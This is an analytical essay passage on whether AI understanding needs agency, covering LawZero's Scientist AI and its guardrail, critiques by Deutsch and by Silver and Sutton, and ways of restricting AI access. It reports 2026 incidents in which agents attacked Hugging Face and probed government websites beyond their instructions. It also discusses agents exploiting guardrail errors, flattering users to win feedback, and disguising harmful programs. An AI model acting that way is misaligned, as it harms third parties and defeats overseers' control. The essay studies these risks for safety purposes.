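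A version of the tandem experiment could separate some of these causes. One copy of a pretrained model could practise on a large set of games, while a second copy trained only on complete records of the first copy's play, including its reasoning. Researchers could then give both copies new types of game and ask them what would happen if a player made a move that neither had tried. Each copy could play half of these new games itself and, for the other half, only read a record of someone else's early moves. DeepSeek's comparison was a step in this direction, but it involved mathematics, where a solver has nothing to explore. No leading developer seems to have published a comparison of this kind on unfamiliar games.

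## The proposal to build AI that understands but does not act

The leading AI models learn both by predicting and by acting, which makes it hard to tell where their understanding comes from. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero want to build a system that only predicts, because they think a system with no goals would be safer. If it could explain how things work and answer what-if questions well, that would also be good evidence that a system can understand without acting on the world itself.

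The idea of a powerful AI that only answers questions is older than today's language models. In 2012 the Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways to control such an "oracle AI". They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. For example, an oracle with its own goals could choose answers that manipulate its readers. In 2019 Eric Drexler suggested that people might never need a single general-purpose agent. He expected AI to develop as a collection of services, each with a limited job such as translating a text or designing a circuit, which together could do what people want from a superintelligence.

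In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which would form theories to explain its data and use them to answer questions with probabilities. They doubt that confining a powerful agent will work, and they compare an AI trained by rewards to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once the bear is grown, it may realise that it can take the fish, and nobody knows whether the cage will hold. They would rather train a system that has no goal of escaping. Researchers working on oracles mostly assumed a finished superintelligence and looked for ways to contain it, whereas LawZero hopes to prevent unwanted goals from forming during training.

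### Intelligence without the rest of agency

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current design. It describes a system as an agent to the extent that it has affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. A language model with internet access has more affordances than a chess-playing robot, because it can send emails and run programs while the robot can only move pieces on a board. Intelligence here means the ability to learn, remember and reason. LawZero wants a system with as much intelligence as possible, few affordances and hardly any goal-directedness.

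On this definition, intelligence is part of agency, but it doesn't follow that a system can be highly intelligent without the other two parts. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said that we can't separate people's understanding of the world from their desires and agency. He thinks machines could be different. The laws of physics, for instance, determine what will happen without preferring any outcome, and a good enough simulator of them would make predictions in the same way.

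Fornasiere and colleagues treat even a slight bias in training as a preference. Suppose it rains on half of all days like today. Developers commonly penalise a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and it then minimises its average penalty by answering 50%. If the developers double the penalty on rainy days, the best answer becomes 67%. For a true probability *p*, it becomes 2*p*/(1 + *p*). The preference distorts the forecaster's belief, as it did with the simulated finger that preferred to be horizontal.

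By the same standard, a language model that only predicts human text has no goals, but it may imitate the people who wrote the text, who did have goals. Developers can also give it goals by training it to follow instructions or by rewarding some of its answers. LawZero's design is supposed to use human text without the model imitating its writers' goals or acquiring goals from training.

### What happens to one sentence

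Suppose the training data include a newspaper interview in which a bank's chairman says, "The bank is sound." An ordinary language model learns that this is the kind of thing people say about banks. If a thousand websites repeat the sentence, the model becomes more likely to repeat it.

LawZero would first rewrite the sentence as something like "The chairman told a newspaper on 3 March that the bank is sound." Fornasiere and colleagues call this contextualization. The new sentence is true even if the bank is about to collapse. LawZero would reserve plain statements of fact for things like direct measurements, the results of computations and proven theorems. The system would then use all its evidence to judge whether the bank is sound.

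The system has two parts, a generator and an estimator. The generator suggests explanations of what the chairman said: perhaps the bank is sound, or perhaps he is afraid that depositors will withdraw their money. The estimator says how probable each explanation is. Say that 90% of similar banks are sound, that chairmen of sound banks always say so, and that chairmen of unsound banks say so nine times in ten. The probability that this bank is sound is then

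0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.91.

The chairman's statement has raised it by only one percentage point. If a thousand websites copied the interview, their copies should raise it hardly any further.

The generator may suggest misleading or self-serving arguments, because the estimator determines how much weight they get. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to methods of proof in which a simple, trusted checker uses suggestions from a powerful but untrusted source. The design therefore restricts what the system does with its thoughts much more than the thoughts themselves. Hills's and Grimm's accounts support this choice, because they locate understanding in the ability to work with ideas.

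A user can then ask whether the bank is sound or what its chairman would say about it, and get different answers. This works only if the system takes "the bank is sound" to mean that the bank is sound, rather than, for example, that most experts would call it sound. Bengio was asked in 2025 which part of the plan might prove hardest, and he said the meanings of such statements might drift during training. He has arguments that they shouldn't, but he couldn't rule it out.

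The remaining part of the design is consequence invariance, which means that training takes no account of what the system's answers lead to. If the data support 91%, training corrects an estimator that answers 70%, but it doesn't reward the estimator for making depositors happy or the bank richer. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning from the effects of answers, as well as rewarding the system for accuracy *after* people start to use it.

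### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The forecaster is not rewarded for forecasts that turn out to be accurate, because some forecasts change the outcomes they predict. This is called performative prediction. Suppose our bank has a 5% chance of failing this year if depositors stay calm and a 99% chance if they all try to withdraw their money. They stay calm unless the system publishes a chance of failure above 20%.

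| Forecast published | Chance that the bank then fails |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 99% |

Either forecast, 5% or 99%, would be accurate if the system published it, but the outcome is more predictable if there is a run on the bank. With the logarithmic penalty from the rain example, the expected penalty is about 0.29 bits for a forecast of 5% and 0.08 bits for one of 99%. A system rewarded for the later accuracy of its forecasts would therefore score better by publishing the 99% forecast and causing the run, even if nobody had given it the goal of harming the bank.

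A system that didn't account for its own influence would avoid this problem but make mistakes, such as publishing 50% without predicting the run that follows. LawZero instead trains the estimator on counterfactual questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail *if the system published 50%*, or 5%. For 50%, the right answer is 99%, because publishing that forecast would start a run. A different answer would not make the estimator more accurate, because the question has already fixed the published forecast.

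Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring the system answers such questions accurately is an open problem. Nobody can publish both a 5% and a 99% forecast about the same bank on the same day and compare the results. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, suggest creating small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. They also assume that the same causal laws will hold in the future as in the past. The system could then learn about bank runs from earlier runs that followed newspaper warnings, though depositors might react more strongly to a forecaster they trusted more.

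Somebody still has to choose which accurate forecast to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores the consequences, such as picking the least definite forecast. Bengio and colleagues would let separate, inspectable software choose the forecast with the lower risk of harm. This seems better for the depositors, but the software then partly decides whether the bank survives, so agency has moved from the predictor to this software.

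Sometimes no forecast is accurate. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a traffic jam is above 50% and crowd onto it otherwise. If the real chance of a jam is 10% in the first case and 90% in the second, every forecast will be wrong. Bengio and colleagues would then have the software look for the forecast with the smallest error, which here is 50%, still 40 percentage points too low.

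The software can also withhold an answer. Before releasing one, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the harm is the bank's failure, publishing a 99% forecast would change the odds from 19 to 1 against to 99 to 1 in favour, an increase of nearly 1,900 times, so the guardrail would block it. Publishing a 5% forecast would leave the odds unchanged, so the guardrail would allow it.

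### What the safety argument proves

Bengio and colleagues aim to show that this kind of training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Ideally, the predictor would match the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach from some initial assumptions and all the data. Real training only approaches this ideal, so it might produce a predictor that has picked up goals. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the probability of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit.

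Their main theorem says that at any point in training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If predictors were set up at random and grouped by how well they score on the training objective, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is a limit on the factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a group. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

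The proof is simply that if the share of dangerous predictors is at most *C* × *R* in every group, it can't be higher overall. The safety argument therefore depends mostly on *C* and *R* being small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but don't prove.

They argue that *R* is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires it to approve 100 harmful replies to each. If one predictor in a hundred would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that would make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

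But errors like these may not be independent. A predictor that wrongly believed flattery to be harmless might approve all 10,000 replies because of that one belief. If one predictor in a hundred had the belief, the share would be one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues stress that their number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. They recognise that a systematic misunderstanding could be dangerous, though they expect that few would happen to serve a particular harm. This seems the weakest point in the argument, because learning systems often repeat the same mistake.

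The case for a small *C* rests on consequence invariance. In his talk, Bengio used the game of Go to show that chance would rarely produce a system that achieves a difficult goal. If only one move in a hundred is good, a random player has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰ of making 100 good moves in a row. Go programs win because their training rewards winning. Scientist AI's training would not reward success at causing harm, so it should have no particular tendency to find the few predictors that could cause harm.

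Rewarding accuracy isn't enough to ensure this. Bengio and colleagues imagine a number that starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at each step. If the predictor forecasts a chance between 25% and 75% that the number will go up, that becomes the real chance. A predictor with the goal of getting the number to 10 could forecast 75% whenever the number was lower and 25% whenever it was higher, and every forecast would be accurate.

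Their formal definition of consequence invariance is meant to exclude this. It requires that training not distinguish between predictors that differ only by a swap of equally probable futures, such as one in which the number rises and its mirror image. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number toward 10, because any push it gives the number at 3 must be matched by an opposite push at −3. As Bengio and colleagues point out, it could still steer the number toward 0, which is its own mirror image. The requirement also applies only to training, so a predictor could lack the symmetry by accident.

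The argument also assumes that the data were not chosen to cause harm and that the ideal reasoner is itself safe behind the guardrail. The second assumption would fail if the data gave no hint of some hazard. The claims about accuracy hold only in the limit of enough data and computing power. Researchers could show that *R* is large by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but failing to find any wouldn't show that *R* is small. The whole plan depends on contextualization, but Bengio and colleagues say what it must achieve without giving a finished procedure for it.

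LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case covers the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, but not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or larger agents that use the predictor as a component.

The last of these exclusions is especially important, because an agent can search for a guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. It will probably stop an agent that proposes a single harmful plan. But if an agent proposes 1,000 of them and the guardrail's mistakes are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is about 63%. This could happen even if the predictor were perfectly honest. Bengio says that designers will have to make sure agents don't exploit the guardrail in this way, and that he has plans for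 doing so.

### What the system gives up

Fornasiere and colleagues say that Scientist AI would run no experiments. If two theories fit all the data equally well, it would average their predictions. Suppose one theory predicts that a new alloy will crack in extreme cold and an equally likely theory predicts that it won't. The system would give a 50% chance of cracking, and an engineer who had to choose between the theories would be right half the time. An experiment that gives the correct answer 90% of the time would raise this to 90%, and taking the majority result of three such independent experiments would raise it to about 97%.

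LawZero says its approach involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This may be true if accuracy means how well the system uses the data it has. But a system that could test the alloy would soon make better predictions about it, so there is a trade-off if we compare Scientist AI with a system that can get new data.

The loss is limited in two ways. It matters only where the theories disagree. If both imply that the alloy is safe at room temperature, averaging them does no harm. And if people test the alloy and give the system the result, it should become 90% confident too, just as an observer who was shown the sign in the maze learned as much as one who went to look at it.

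People also wouldn't have to think of the experiment themselves. According to the 2025 proposal, Scientist AI's predictions can be turned into experiment designs without an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Bengio has since described the system as a theoretical scientist who doesn't plan experiments, but added that its predictions could later help plan them.

One way to do this is to ask the system what each theory predicts about each possible experiment. Suppose a cold test has a 90% chance of producing a crack under the first theory and a 10% chance under the second. For an X-ray test, the chances of a suspicious image are 60% and 50%. If the two theories start out equally likely, the cold test would give about 0.53 bits of information on average and the X-ray less than 0.01, so the engineers should do the cold test. Active inference uses the same measure of information gain to explain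 why animals explore. Here the system only supplies the predictions, which it can do without wanting to know the answer. A few lines of ordinary software rank the tests, and people decide whether to run one.

Fornasiere and colleagues also say that users would have no way to give the system a drive to experiment. Users could still ask it what an experiment would show, since the question doesn't give the system a drive to run the experiment.

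The system mostly gives up speed. Fifty rounds of testing would take nearly a year if people ran one a week, but less than two months if a machine ran one a day. Engineers could save this time by connecting the predictor to an automated laboratory, but the combination would be an agent, and the safety argument doesn't cover it.

### Can it learn what causes what?

Some critics think Scientist AI would lose much more than speed. They argue that nobody can work out the correct causal model without either taking actions or making causal assumptions. They add that an AI can learn new causal models through reinforcement learning, which Scientist AI rules out. In their view, a system built on conditional probabilities can only learn associations, however much data it has.

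The first part of this is correct, as the causal hierarchy theorem shows, but the theorem allows causal assumptions to take the place of action. Bengio and colleagues assume in their causal models that causes don't come after their effects. Another reasonable assumption is that people are usually right when they say what caused what. Scientist AI's data would also include the results of a great many experiments, and Lampinen and colleagues' passive learners could learn from others' experiments how to run their own.

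The complaint about conditional probabilities seems to confuse the probability of Y given X with the probability *that X causes Y* given the record of an experiment. Both are conditional probabilities, but the first may reflect only an association. In the earlier example, an experimenter set X to 1 a hundred times, and Y was 1 about 80 times. That result is more than 200 million times as likely if X causes Y as it is if Y causes X or a hidden factor causes both. A system that reasons correctly from the record will be almost certain that X causes Y, even though it did not set X itself.

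Critics can reply that such a system would just organise what people already know and wouldn't really be a scientist. This seems too strong, because combining results from different laboratories can answer questions that none of them asked. But the objection is more plausible where the existing data can't settle a question. Bengio and colleagues' case for accuracy requires the growing dataset to reveal as much about causes as all the observable facts could, and they don't show that any actual dataset would. In subjects where people have run few experiments, Scientist AI might have to answer many causal questions with a probability of 50% until someone ran more.

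### Will tools turn into agents?

In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that AI tools tend to turn into agents, for two reasons. The first is economic, since a system that has to wait for a person to carry out its advice is slower and less useful than one that acts on its own. The second is that agents should become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from, what to look up, and which calculations to do next.

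Bengio largely accepts the economic argument. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he agreed that the world is demanding agents and said he could have explained his plans better. He wants companies to first use Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates whether another system's proposed action would cause harm. Later, he wants to turn the predictor itself into an agent, which could estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then carry out the best one. He believes a modified form of training would give this agent the same kind of safety guarantee, but the published argument covers only the predictor.

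So Scientist AI has changed from a proposal for an AI that never acts into a proposal to build the understanding first, without goals, and add the goals later where people can see them. If the predictor is as good as LawZero hopes, it will understand a great deal before anyone makes it part of an agent. This order matters to whether understanding requires agency, even if the finished product is an agent.

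The argument about intelligence is harder to answer. Scientist AI's generator already chooses which explanations to consider, which is a small part of what Gwern has in mind. Bengio and colleagues would also let the larger system search databases and run programs, provided that this serves only to answer the current question more accurately and never trains the predictor to influence the world. This would recover more of the advantage of acting, but the system would still not be allowed to learn from the effects of its own actions as they happen, which may matter most in an unfamiliar situation. The ARC-AGI-3 games put players in such a situation, and nobody has yet shown how well a Scientist AI would do at them.

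### Bad plans and fast competitors

A system without goals can still give dangerous advice. Suppose someone asks how to cure cancer, and the most effective plan is to build a powerful agent and set it to work on the problem. An honest predictor might give that plan, and the user might follow it. The agent could then get out of control, even though the predictor did not choose the plan for any purpose of its own.

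LawZero has some defences against this. The guardrail can withhold a plan if releasing it would make some specified harm more likely, and a user can ask about side effects and expect an honest answer. Fornasiere and colleagues would also prevent ordinary users from asking how agents would behave, since asking what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug is a way of getting the recipe. But these defences work only if the designers have specified the right harms. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm that could withstand determined attempts to get round it would arguably solve the whole problem of making AI safe. They say their guardrail needs less than that because the predictor isn't trying to get round the definition, but this reasoning doesn't cover a malicious user, who might try to.

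Bengio thinks that misuse may now be a greater danger than accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent the latter. He told Wiblin that a small group could use advanced AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship, so technical work must go together with international agreements. Someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could also remove the guardrail.

Another worry is that LawZero will be too slow. If systems that explore learn faster, companies that build them will stay ahead. Bengio thinks Scientist AI might be more capable than its rivals, because it would learn to model what is true instead of what people say. Wiblin doubted this, because companies would then be investing in the idea. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. That may explain why they haven't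 tried the idea, but it isn't evidence that it would work. Bengio and colleagues argue that their system could in principle recover everything an ordinary language model learns from the same data, but they haven't tested this.

Money is a more immediate problem. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale model would cost billions. Bengio answers the worry about arriving too late by arguing that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, so it would be irrational not to try. This is a good reason to fund the research alongside other approaches, as he recommends, but it is little help in judging whether LawZero will finish in time.

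LawZero could reuse much of the data and many of the techniques behind current models, which should help. But even the more modest plan for a guardrail requires a very capable predictor. An agent much more capable than the predictor could describe a harmful program as routine maintenance, and the predictor, even if it is honest, might wrongly predict that the program is safe.

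## The objection that restricting an AI costs it understanding

LawZero would build understanding first and leave action until later, if ever. Other researchers object that a system without enough freedom will never understand much, but they disagree about which freedom it needs. The physicist David Deutsch says it needs freedom of thought, while the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton want AI systems to act and learn from the results.

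### A mind that may think anything

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch reserves "thinking" for processes that create understanding. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that all such processes work by guessing explanations and then criticising them. Even copying can require this. Someone who sees a neighbour cut a groove in a piece of wood and fill it with dry kindling has to guess that he wants to make a fire, and what each step contributes, before she can copy him.

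Most guesses are wrong, and there are too many possible ideas to try them all. Chess programs face a similar problem, since they can't examine every way a game might continue. Deutsch says that every improvement in these programs since Alan Turing's design of 1948 has come from restricting their search more narrowly to moves that are likely to win. This works because the aim of the game never changes. But someone trying to understand something may realise halfway through that she has been asking the wrong question, so nobody can say in advance which ideas she will need. Deutsch concludes that an artificial general intelligence must be free to consider any idea, to choose its own methods and objectives, and to disobey. In the middle of a chess game, it might decide to play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or invent a new game.

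Cases like the discovery of penicillin support him. Alexander Fleming was growing bacteria in 1928 when mould got into one of his dishes, and he wondered why the bacteria near the mould had died. Someone who could think only about how to grow bacteria would have thrown the dish away.

Deutsch's historical evidence is less convincing. People made almost no technical progress for hundreds of thousands of years, and he blames cultures that trained children to dread anything new. Small populations and the lack of writing might also explain this, though he thinks population has never been the biggest factor. Even if he is right, these people could make clothes and campfires, and he argues that nobody can copy such complex skills without understanding what the steps are for. So even under the harshest restriction on thought he describes, people still understood a good deal, though they couldn't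 add to it.

Deutsch also thinks that a stream of external rewards and punishments would poison creative thought. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, is a difficult case for this claim. Its training rewarded only the results of its games, yet Silver, who helped build it, and Sutton report in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that it discovered fundamentally new strategies, which changed how people play. Deutsch could answer that AlphaZero never asked whether chess was worth playing. That is true, but it suggests that a thinker needs the freedom to question its aims when choosing what to understand, and may not need that freedom to understand what it has chosen.

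Little of this involves outward action. A system that can only output text can still refuse a request or suggest a better question. Deutsch himself accepts that courts could fine a criminal AI and so reduce its access to physical resources, as they do with people. A fine limits what someone can do but leaves her free to think what she likes. Galileo was under house arrest when he wrote his main work on motion. His confinement kept him from some new experiments, but he could still draw on what he had learned from experiments he had done decades earlier.

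Criticizing a guess about nature includes testing it, but the person who makes the guess doesn't have to run the test. The need for criticism therefore doesn't by itself extend the argument to action. Einstein stayed in Germany while British astronomers travelled to photograph the eclipse of 1919, and their photographs supported his theory of gravity.

Deutsch's argument counts most heavily against restricting a system's thoughts. Suppose developers train a model never to reason about how diseases spread, so that it can't help anyone start an epidemic. It will also be unable to work out how to stop one. The developers could avoid this loss by letting the model reason freely and withholding its dangerous answers. But the claim that the whole space of ideas must be open seems too strong. A person who can't think clearly about epidemics may understand the tides well, though nobody knows beforehand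 how much else a gap in understanding will affect.

The argument also counts against fixing a system's goals. Deutsch wrote in 2019 that he expected nobody to create a general intelligence by setting a measurable objective and training a program to meet it. Developers train nearly all AI systems this way, and LawZero plans to do the same with its predictor. Since 2019, systems trained with this method have worked out the rules of unfamiliar games without being told them, as GPT-6 Astra did in ARC-AGI-3. Deutsch can reply that solving puzzles someone else has set is still not general intelligence, but the method has achieved more than his argument suggested it would.

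### The ceiling on human data

Silver and Sutton have a more practical complaint about training language models mainly on what people have written. They think strong systems have already used most of the human data that could improve them, or soon will. That data also can't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has thought of yet. Silver and Sutton expect the next systems to learn mostly from their own experience, over months or years.

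One of their examples is AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by practising with a system that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Human judgement can also limit what a system learns. If an expert scores cake recipes by reading them, a system trained on the scores will never find out that some odd-looking recipe is delicious. Silver and Sutton would rather have someone eat the cake and report how it tasted. Similarly, they argue that a system trained on the thoughts of people who lived 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and could not correct this without testing its ideas against the world.

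As with the similar argument from active inference, a limit on what a system can discover isn't a lack of understanding. The system also may not have to gather the new experience itself. Kepler, for example, used Tycho Brahe's observations to discover that planets move in ellipses.

AlphaProof's experience was also confined to interacting with a program that checks formal proofs, which doesn't need a connection to anything else. AlphaProof is about as close as engineers have come to one of Chalmers's pure thinkers, and it still got well beyond the proofs it started with. So it is evidence that learning needs some interaction, but that the interaction can be restricted. Mathematics may be a special case, though. In medicine, for example, someone has to collect data from patients. Silver and Sutton also point out that earlier systems trained in simulations did not transfer to real problems,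 which are open-ended and rarely come with a precise definition of success.

The best argument for this objection is that any fixed set of data becomes less useful as the learner improves, because the tests worth running depend on what it already knows. Suppose an alloy cracks below a certain temperature, and engineers have divided the possible range into 1,024 equal steps. A learner that chooses each test based on the last result can start in the middle and halve the range every time, so it finds the right step in 10 tests. If someone must choose all the tests beforehand, they need to include 1,023 temperatures to be sure of finding it.

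This large advantage comes from choosing the tests, not from carrying them out. A system that can only display text could choose the ten temperatures and send them to a technician one at a time.

Silver and Sutton's proposal would also change the effect of restricting a system in use. If a model's parameters are frozen, its developers can take away its tools without removing anything it has learned. But Silver and Sutton want agents that keep learning for as long as they work, and restricting such an agent's actions would also limit what it could learn from then on.

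These agents would need goals as well. If a user asked for help getting fitter, the system might reward itself for some combination of her heart rate, hours of sleep and step count. Her feedback would adjust the combination, so Silver and Sutton hope that people could correct a bad goal before it did much damage. This would work for mistakes that people notice in time. But the agent might also learn to get good feedback in other ways, such as flattering the user, and then the corrections would make things worse. Silver and Sutton admit that they can't guarantee perfect alignment, that agents which pursue long-term goals on their own leave people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems which give up human ways of reasoning may be harder to interpret.

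They take some comfort from the slowness of the physical world. Even if an AI designs a drug overnight, doctors still have to run trials, and delays like this might slow AI's self-improvement. But they only slow learning that depends on physical experience. AlphaProof produced its 100 million proofs without a laboratory, and an agent that works through software can also do harm as fast as the software runs.

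### Learning with people

Pezzulo, Parr and Friston cite Silver and Sutton with some sympathy but worry more about losing oversight. They compare three routes to AI systems that can act well in the world. One is to keep training systems passively and add more data, such as video, human demonstrations and simulations. This may be enough for many purposes, since a person who wants a robot to clean the house may not care how it learned to.

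Another is to let systems learn by acting on their surroundings. They wouldn't necessarily need bodies. A digital sports coach, for example, could give athletes advice and learn which advice improves their performance. Pezzulo and colleagues think that such systems might understand the world more deeply, but accept that people would have fewer opportunities to oversee them and might be unable to follow what the systems had understood. Learning in the physical world is also slow and expensive, partly because machines wear out.

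Pezzulo and colleagues seem to favor the remaining route, in which systems would learn by working with people. They compare it to football, where a player learns to pass to teammates who are ready to receive the ball. A player who ignored her teammates would have more freedom but learn less about passing. In this example, restricting what the learner does helps make the learning possible.

They hope that a system trained in this way would come to share our picture of the world, including our norms. This is a hypothesis, and they say nobody has established whether the method is feasible or effective. It might also mean giving up some superhuman abilities, if people have to be able to follow what the system does. I'm more worried that the system could learn people's norms without caring about them, as a con artist does by working closely with others.

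Their comparison bears on two of the four kinds of restriction, those on what a system may do while it learns and those on whether it has goals of its own. They think such goals would help it build richer models. Like the argument in *Generating meaning*, their comparison doesn't count against taking away a trained system's tools.

### What partial access allows

Human learners nearly always work under restrictions. Researchers couldn't ethically make randomly chosen people smoke for thirty years, so from the 1950s they compared smokers with non-smokers, heavy smokers with light smokers, and people who had quit with people who hadn't. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that a gene might cause both the smoking and the lung cancer. An experiment would have answered him sooner, but instead the argument took years, while people went on smoking. The restriction delayed the answer and made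 it less certain, but researchers still found out what smoking does.

Children's lives are even more restricted. A toddler behind a stair gate can still knock over blocks, so she will learn plenty about falling objects, though not much about stairs. Her parents will open the gate when she seems ready. The comparison with AI is weak in one respect, since a toddler who gets past the gate mainly endangers herself, while an AI that gets past its restrictions could endanger others.

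AI developers have several options between total isolation and unrestricted access.

| Arrangement | What the system can learn | What it may miss | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulator | The consequences of the rules its designers built in | Anything the designers left out or got wrong | Little, unless the system gets out |
| Read-only access | Facts it chooses to look up | The results of tests that nobody has run | It may reveal information in its requests, or find ways to do more than read |
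| Experiments carried out by people | The effects of interventions it proposes and people accept | Anything that needs many quick trials | People may run a dangerous experiment that looks safe |
| Access widened in stages | More at each stage, including the effects of its own actions | Anything beyond the current stage | Failures that earlier stages did not reveal |

Simulators are good for exploring the consequences of known rules, and AlphaZero's new strategies show how much there can be to find. But a system can't learn about tides from a simulated harbour that has none, however long it trains there. Pezzulo and colleagues mention friction, mechanical wear and delays between a command and the movement as real-world complications that make learning harder for robots.

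Read-only access lets a system choose what it observes, as the agent in the maze did when it went to look at the sign. This doesn't help if the answer isn't written down anywhere. Read-only access is also hard to enforce, because requesting a web page is already a small action on someone else's computer.

When people carry out the experiments, the system can learn about causes that nobody has investigated, and people can refuse tests that look dangerous. This is probably the best arrangement where experiments are slow. If each test of the alloy takes a week, waiting an hour for a technician to read the request hardly matters. The arrangement would not work for AlphaProof, which needed millions of trials.

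Widening access in stages lets developers find out how a system behaves before they give it more to do. But a good record at one stage is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks without a serious incident. If incidents are independent and happen in 0.3% of tasks, there is still about a 5% chance of a clean record. At that rate, the next 100,000 tasks would produce about 300 incidents. Wider access also creates new ways to fail, and the earlier tasks may provide no evidence about these.

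### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation, OpenAI paused runs in its research clusters in which its frontier models could execute code. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards has involved great cost and delayed its research.

In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* connects the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen and test its research environments and expand its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

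On 25 September, OpenAI decided to pause again, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer (Associated Press, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The incidents did not appear to have exposed any non-public information. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

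Training resumed on 1 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI announced this on 23 October and said that it had tightened security and barred internet access. By then it was giving a different reason for the pause, that a research model had gained limited internet access in September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training resumed 11 days after the pause began, which would put the start of the pause at about 20 September, several days before OpenAI publicly announced it.

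Two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but by late October they had not verified this. Anthropic also paused some of its training environments in 2026.

We can learn little from these events about how restriction affects understanding, because nobody measured that. OpenAI reported financial costs and delays. Stopping a model's training for 11 days doesn't erase what it has learned, though the model does miss whatever it would have learned in that time.

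The ban on internet access is more interesting because it was still in place when training resumed. OpenAI evidently thinks reinforcement learning is worth doing without the internet, so at least one leading developer doesn't believe an AI needs unrestricted interaction to learn from its actions. It would be useful to know what the ban prevents models from learning. If models trained under it were worse at predicting how live websites respond but no worse at chemistry, the gap in their understanding would be local, like the toddler's ignorance of stairs. To find out, researchers would have to keep the rest of the training the same, which a company racing its competitors is unlikely to do.

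The incidents are also a warning about every arrangement in the table, because each is only as safe as the limits that enforce it, and some of those limits failed in 2026.

### Whether restriction could wrong the system

Deutsch also argues that restricting an AI could be immoral. He thinks an artificial general intelligence would be a person, and he compares building one that had no choice but to play chess to bringing up a child so that she could never decide for herself how to live. He says both would be immoral, and the victim would have every right to rebel. In his view, the way to prevent a rebellion is to give these minds the same rights as people and bring them up as members of an open society. He doesn't extend this argument to the AI of 2019, and says that giving Siri humiliating tasks may be weird but doesn't harm Siri.

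Other philosophers think the problem may arise sooner. Moret (2025), in *AI Welfare Risks*, argues that AI systems may have welfare in the near future, meaning that things could go well or badly for them. If so, reinforcement learning and restrictions on their behaviour could harm them. If welfare is getting what one wants, a restriction harms a system that wants to do the forbidden thing. If welfare is pleasure and the absence of pain, a restriction harms only a system that can feel.

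The worry is clearest for a mind like ours. It would be terrible to lock up an innocent person, watch everything she did and alter her until she wanted what we wanted. Some philosophers argue that it would also be wrong to do this to a detailed copy of a human brain running on a computer. Developers use or plan to use roughly these methods to make AI safe.

MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work, reports that Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) consider the tension between AI safety and AI welfare "moderately strong" and call for ways of thinking that account for both. It also reports that Moret would give moral consideration to systems with at least a one-in-1,000 chance of having welfare. If a company runs a million copies of a system that just meets this standard, the expected number with welfare is 1,000, although the actual number is probably either a million or none.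 That seems enough to justify some care. But anyone who takes such small probabilities seriously should also take seriously a one-in-1,000 chance that an unrestricted system would cause a disaster. Moret accepts that the two concerns conflict and sees this as a further reason to develop AI more slowly.

*Understand, align, cooperate* replies that people exaggerate the conflict. Some tensions are real, but many of the best ways to protect AI systems would also protect people, and those who think only about the trade-offs may overlook these. For example, better methods for reading a model's internal states might reveal both a plan to deceive its users and signs of distress. This seems right, but it doesn't help much when developers have to decide whether to give a system internet access that it apparently wants and might misuse.

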